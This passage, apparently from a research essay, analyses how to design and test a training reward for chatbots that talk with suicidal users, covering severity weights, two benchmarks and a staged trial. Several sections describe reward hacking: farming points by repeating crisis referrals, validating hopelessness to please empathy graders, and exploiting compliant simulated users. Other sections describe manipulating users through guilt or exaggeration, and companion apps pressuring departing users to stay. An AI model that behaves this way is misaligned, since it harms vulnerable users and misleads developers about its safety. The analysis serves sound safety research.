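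Safe engagement ranks first even without D, but D matters if the model never engages safely at first, because training can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. Training will then compare bare referrals with warm talk, pushing the model towards warm talk without D and towards deflection with it. A developer would therefore have to show the model good conversations before starting reinforcement learning, and those examples would need far more variety than 14 templates.

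The penalty of −5 is also much too weak by itself. If bare referrals never contain dangerous help, attempts at safe engagement would earn more than referrals on average until about 17% of the attempts contained such help, a rate no company should accept. For referrals to earn more once one attempt in 1,000 is dangerous, the penalty would have to be about −1,100. But if the grader wrongly flagged one safe conversation in 500, a penalty that large would lower the average reward for safe engagement to about −0.7, and the model would go back to deflecting.

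No single penalty can solve this, so a developer could use a moderate penalty in training and separately require the model to meet a limit on dangerous replies before release. Such a limit is even more necessary with OpenAI's multiplied reward, because that reward cannot fall below zero.

### Changing the weights with severity

A user with a passive wish to die and a user who intends to act tonight need different things from a conversation. The reward can reflect this by giving B and D more weight as the danger rises.

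| User's suicidal ideation (all numbers invented) | Weights for U, B and D | Bare referral | Warm talk | Staying engaged safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Active, no intent | 1, 2, 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 2.25 |
| Intent to act | 1, 3, 2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 3.0 |

The order stays the same at every level, but dropping the referral lowers the score more as the danger increases. The weights can also change which of two reasonable conversations scores higher. Suppose one chatbot explores the user's feelings thoroughly and makes some progress towards help (U of 0.9, B of 0.4), while another is brisker and makes more progress towards help (U of 0.5, B of 0.7), and neither encourages dependence. With a passive user, the thorough conversation scores higher, by 1.3 to 1.2. With a user who intends to act, the brisk one does, by 2.6 to 2.1.

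What counts as progress should also depend on the user's level of risk. If the woman with the landlord's letter has a passive wish to die, a plan to tell a friend at the weekend is real progress. If she intends to act tonight, the same plan should earn almost no reward, because she needs somebody with her or on the phone now.

In simulated training, the developer writes the scenario and knows how much danger the user is in, so the grader doesn't have to estimate it. With real users the grader would have to, and the level of danger can change within a conversation. The safest rule is probably to apply the weights for the highest level the user reaches, though this would make some responses more urgent than necessary.

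### How the reward could fail

A model will learn to exploit any gap between its score and the result the developer wanted, and simulated users create one such gap. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that current simulated clients disclose too readily, accept a therapist's suggestions without resistance and resolve their main problem in a single session. If a simulated user agrees to call her sister as soon as the chatbot suggests it, the chatbot gets full marks without learning how to respond when a user refuses.

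Google DeepMind measured how much its simulator overstated the model's improvement. By the AI grader's scores, training improved the model by 0.34 points in interviews with simulated patients, but by 0.21 points when psychiatrists played the same patients. The trained model also sent a median of 60 messages per interview with the psychiatrists, compared with 16 in simulation. The simulator correctly showed that the trained model was better overall, but it poorly predicted the cases in which the improvement was large.

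Sabour and colleagues try to fix this by attaching a level of trust to each fact about the simulated client, who mentions symptoms early but withholds painful memories until the relationship is strong enough. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) instead train the simulator against a second model whose task is to distinguish simulated users from real ones. A mental health chatbot's failure rates with the improved simulator correlated strongly with its failure rates in real use. For a reward about suicide, the simulator would also need users who decline help for different reasons, agree just to end the conversation, or falsely say they have called someone.

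Graders can also mistake warm wording for understanding. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open mental health chatbots that gave suitable crisis resources in 85% to 92% of direct, single-message tests. In longer conversations, the most common failure was that the chatbot validated each hopeless statement without ever offering another way to look at it. Every reply seemed kind, but after 12 to 15 turns the simulated user was more hopeless than at the start. A grader that scored each message for empathy would have rated the whole conversation highly.

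Scoring how the user responds would help. *CARE* (2026), which predicts how clients in text counselling would rate their alliance with the counsellor, found lower predicted ratings in sessions where clients reacted negatively to supportive messages and higher ones where clients responded well to being challenged. Developers can also test whether jargon or length inflates a grader's scores. Huang and colleagues added therapy jargon and extra length to replies, and neither raised the AI grader's scores.

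A more basic weakness is that graders often can't tell which individual conversations are better. In the DeepMind study, the AI grader preferred the trained model in 55 of the 60 pairs and the psychiatrists preferred it in 46, but they agreed on individual pairs no more often than they would by chance. The AI grader came from the same model family as the model that supplied the training reward. An OpenAI model that graded simulated interviews also favoured the trained version, but by a smaller margin (0.165 points instead of 0.270).

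A model could also earn points for B by repeating the crisis line referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the chatbot that kept up its referral longest rarely asked about the user's safety, but a reward that counted referrals would have scored it highest. The grader should therefore give credit for the first clear referral and then only for something new, such as asking what puts the user off, offering a text line or finding someone she would be willing to tell. That would reward the questions used in the trials on barriers to seeking help, though the trials' results differ on how much such questions achieve.

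Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for overcoming patients' guardedness could learn to manipulate them. It might exaggerate how easy a call will be, or make the user feel guilty about her family. Even if these tactics got more people to call, they would be wrong, partly because a user who learns that the chatbot misled her may not trust the next referral. The reward would need to heavily penalize false statements about crisis services.

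### When long conversations look like success

A long conversation can mean that the user finds the chatbot helpful, or that the chatbot pressures them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In about two in five of 1,200 farewells, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, which focuses on wellness, used none of these tactics.

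A company that counted minutes or messages as a sign of benefit would have rewarded the manipulation. The reward should therefore give no credit for conversation length, and D should rise when a chatbot pleads with a user to stay. But a suicidal user who types goodbye may be about to attempt suicide. The chatbot ought to ask whether she is safe, and a crude rule against delaying goodbyes would penalize that question. The grader has to distinguish a question about her safety from an appeal to stay for the chatbot's sake.

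Penalising length isn't a good solution either. DeepMind deducted points in training once an interview reached 30 messages from the chatbot, and the deduction grew until 40. That makes sense for an interview with a fixed purpose, but it would cut short a user who needs an hour before she can say that she has a plan. Developers could instead look at changes over several weeks. If the user speaks to other people less as she uses the chatbot more, D should rise even if no single conversation contains anything manipulative.

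### VERA-MH and K-Bench as graders

Two recent benchmarks could supply much of the scoring. One is VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, compares it with clinicians' judgement. VERA-MH's criteria correspond roughly to U (whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly and holds a supportive conversation), B (whether it guides the user to human care) and D (whether it respects the limits of an AI).

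To get VERA-MH's best rating for guiding a user to care, a chatbot has to address whatever keeps her from seeking help. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for asking safety questions repeatedly without a reason, and gives its worst rating to one that encourages reliance on AI over people. A single serious failure in a dimension decides the rating for that dimension, so kindness elsewhere can't make up for it.

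Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an AI grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. That is high enough for the grader to be useful in training. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well they conveyed their intended level of risk, so even a grader that scores conversations correctly could train the model to respond to users unlike real ones. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

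*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is broader and put 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. The conversations cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and some involve no risk. The AI grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of individual clinicians agreed on 89.4%.

These figures don't show that the grader is better than a clinician. A consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician is. The percentages also include agreement by chance, which is high when nearly every model does well on an item. On clinical judgement, for example, the models averaged 99.8 out of 100, so a grader that approved every response would nearly always have been right.

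The grader did worse at judging how severe the suicide risk was, which matters most for setting the weights. It matched the consensus in 77.5% of cases, and clinicians agreed with one another in only 65.7%. A reward that relied on this judgement would use the wrong weights in more than a fifth of conversations.

K-Bench is most informative about risk exploration, meaning how well a chatbot finds out what danger the user is in. Scores on this measure ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, although nearly all the models were good at supportive conversation. That is another reason to score safety questions separately instead of assuming that a warm chatbot will ask them. The researchers also found their simulated users similar to real ones, but the real conversations came from 50 people who had shown no sign of risk, so the comparison provides little evidence about how realistic the simulated suicidal users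 are.

Anyone can download VERA-MH's code and scoring guide, so developers can build it into training, but a model trained on it will naturally score well on it. K-Bench is better for testing a model after training because its scenarios and scoring examples are private.

### A staged trial

A high score on either benchmark would show that a chatbot behaves as clinicians think it should. Finding out whether users are better off would require a trial, which should be run in stages because of the risks.

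The first stage would involve no patients. Clinicians and people who have been suicidal in the past would play users, as the psychiatrists did for DeepMind, and try to make the chatbot fail. Simulated conversations would make the sample large enough to check for rare failures. If one conversation in 1,000 produced a dangerous reply, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 conversations would be about 5%. A team could require 3,000 consecutive conversations without a dangerous reply before going further.

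In the second stage, perhaps 50 adults who were already in treatment and had suicidal thoughts without intent would use the chatbot while a clinician read along. The clinician could stop a reply or take over the conversation at any time. The group would be too small to show whether the chatbot works, but this stage could reveal practical problems, such as participants hiding things because they know someone is watching.

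The third stage would be a randomised trial. One group would use a chatbot that gives a brief, kind referral, and the other would use one trained to stay engaged safely. Both chatbots would show the crisis line in the first reply, because withholding it from anyone would be unethical. The main outcome would be whether the participant had contacted a person or service about their suicidal thoughts within a week. Researchers would also measure suicidal thoughts after a day, a week and a month, record any suicide attempts, and ask how much time participants spent with the chatbot and with other people.

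A trial would need answers from about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Koko trial (49% against 40% among those who answered). If the same share of people failed to reply as in that trial, it would have to recruit about 1,100 per group. Staff should therefore phone anyone who doesn't answer, which is also safer because silence could mean that something has gone wrong.

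Detecting an effect on suicide attempts would take many more people. If, hypothetically, 3% of one group and 2% of the other made an attempt, the trial would need about 3,800 people per group. A first trial would probably have to use contact with human help as its main outcome, which is a weaker measure because some people who make contact will get poor help.

Participants in both groups would need human backup. They would give a phone number, a location and an emergency contact when they joined, and trained staff would be on duty whenever the chatbot was available. The consent form would have to say plainly when staff might call emergency services, even if this put off some of the people the chatbot is meant to reach.

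The team should write its stopping rules before the trial begins and give an independent board the power to enforce them. One confirmed case of dangerous help should pause the chatbot until the cause is known. The board should review every attempt as it happens, and stop the trial if the new chatbot appears to be causing harm. For example, chance alone would put nine or more of the first ten attempts in the group using the new chatbot only about 1% of the time, and the board might reasonably act on much weaker evidence than that. It should also watch for participants who withdraw from friends or stop going to treatment, since those changes may come before any crisis.

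Human backup makes the trial safer but limits what it can prove. A chatbot that does well with staff on call might do worse in an ordinary app without them. If the results were good, a company could introduce the new version to randomly chosen groups of users over several months, keeping some human backup and comparing the groups throughout.

A trial could also test the reward itself by scoring every conversation for U, B and D and checking whether the scores predict who gets help. That comparison would be imperfect, because any chatbot would score well with users who were already willing to call someone. A stronger test would randomly assign people to versions of the chatbot trained with different weights, such as one with the weight on B doubled. If that version scored higher on B but no more of its users reached another person, the developer would have to change how the grader measures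 progress before training the next model.
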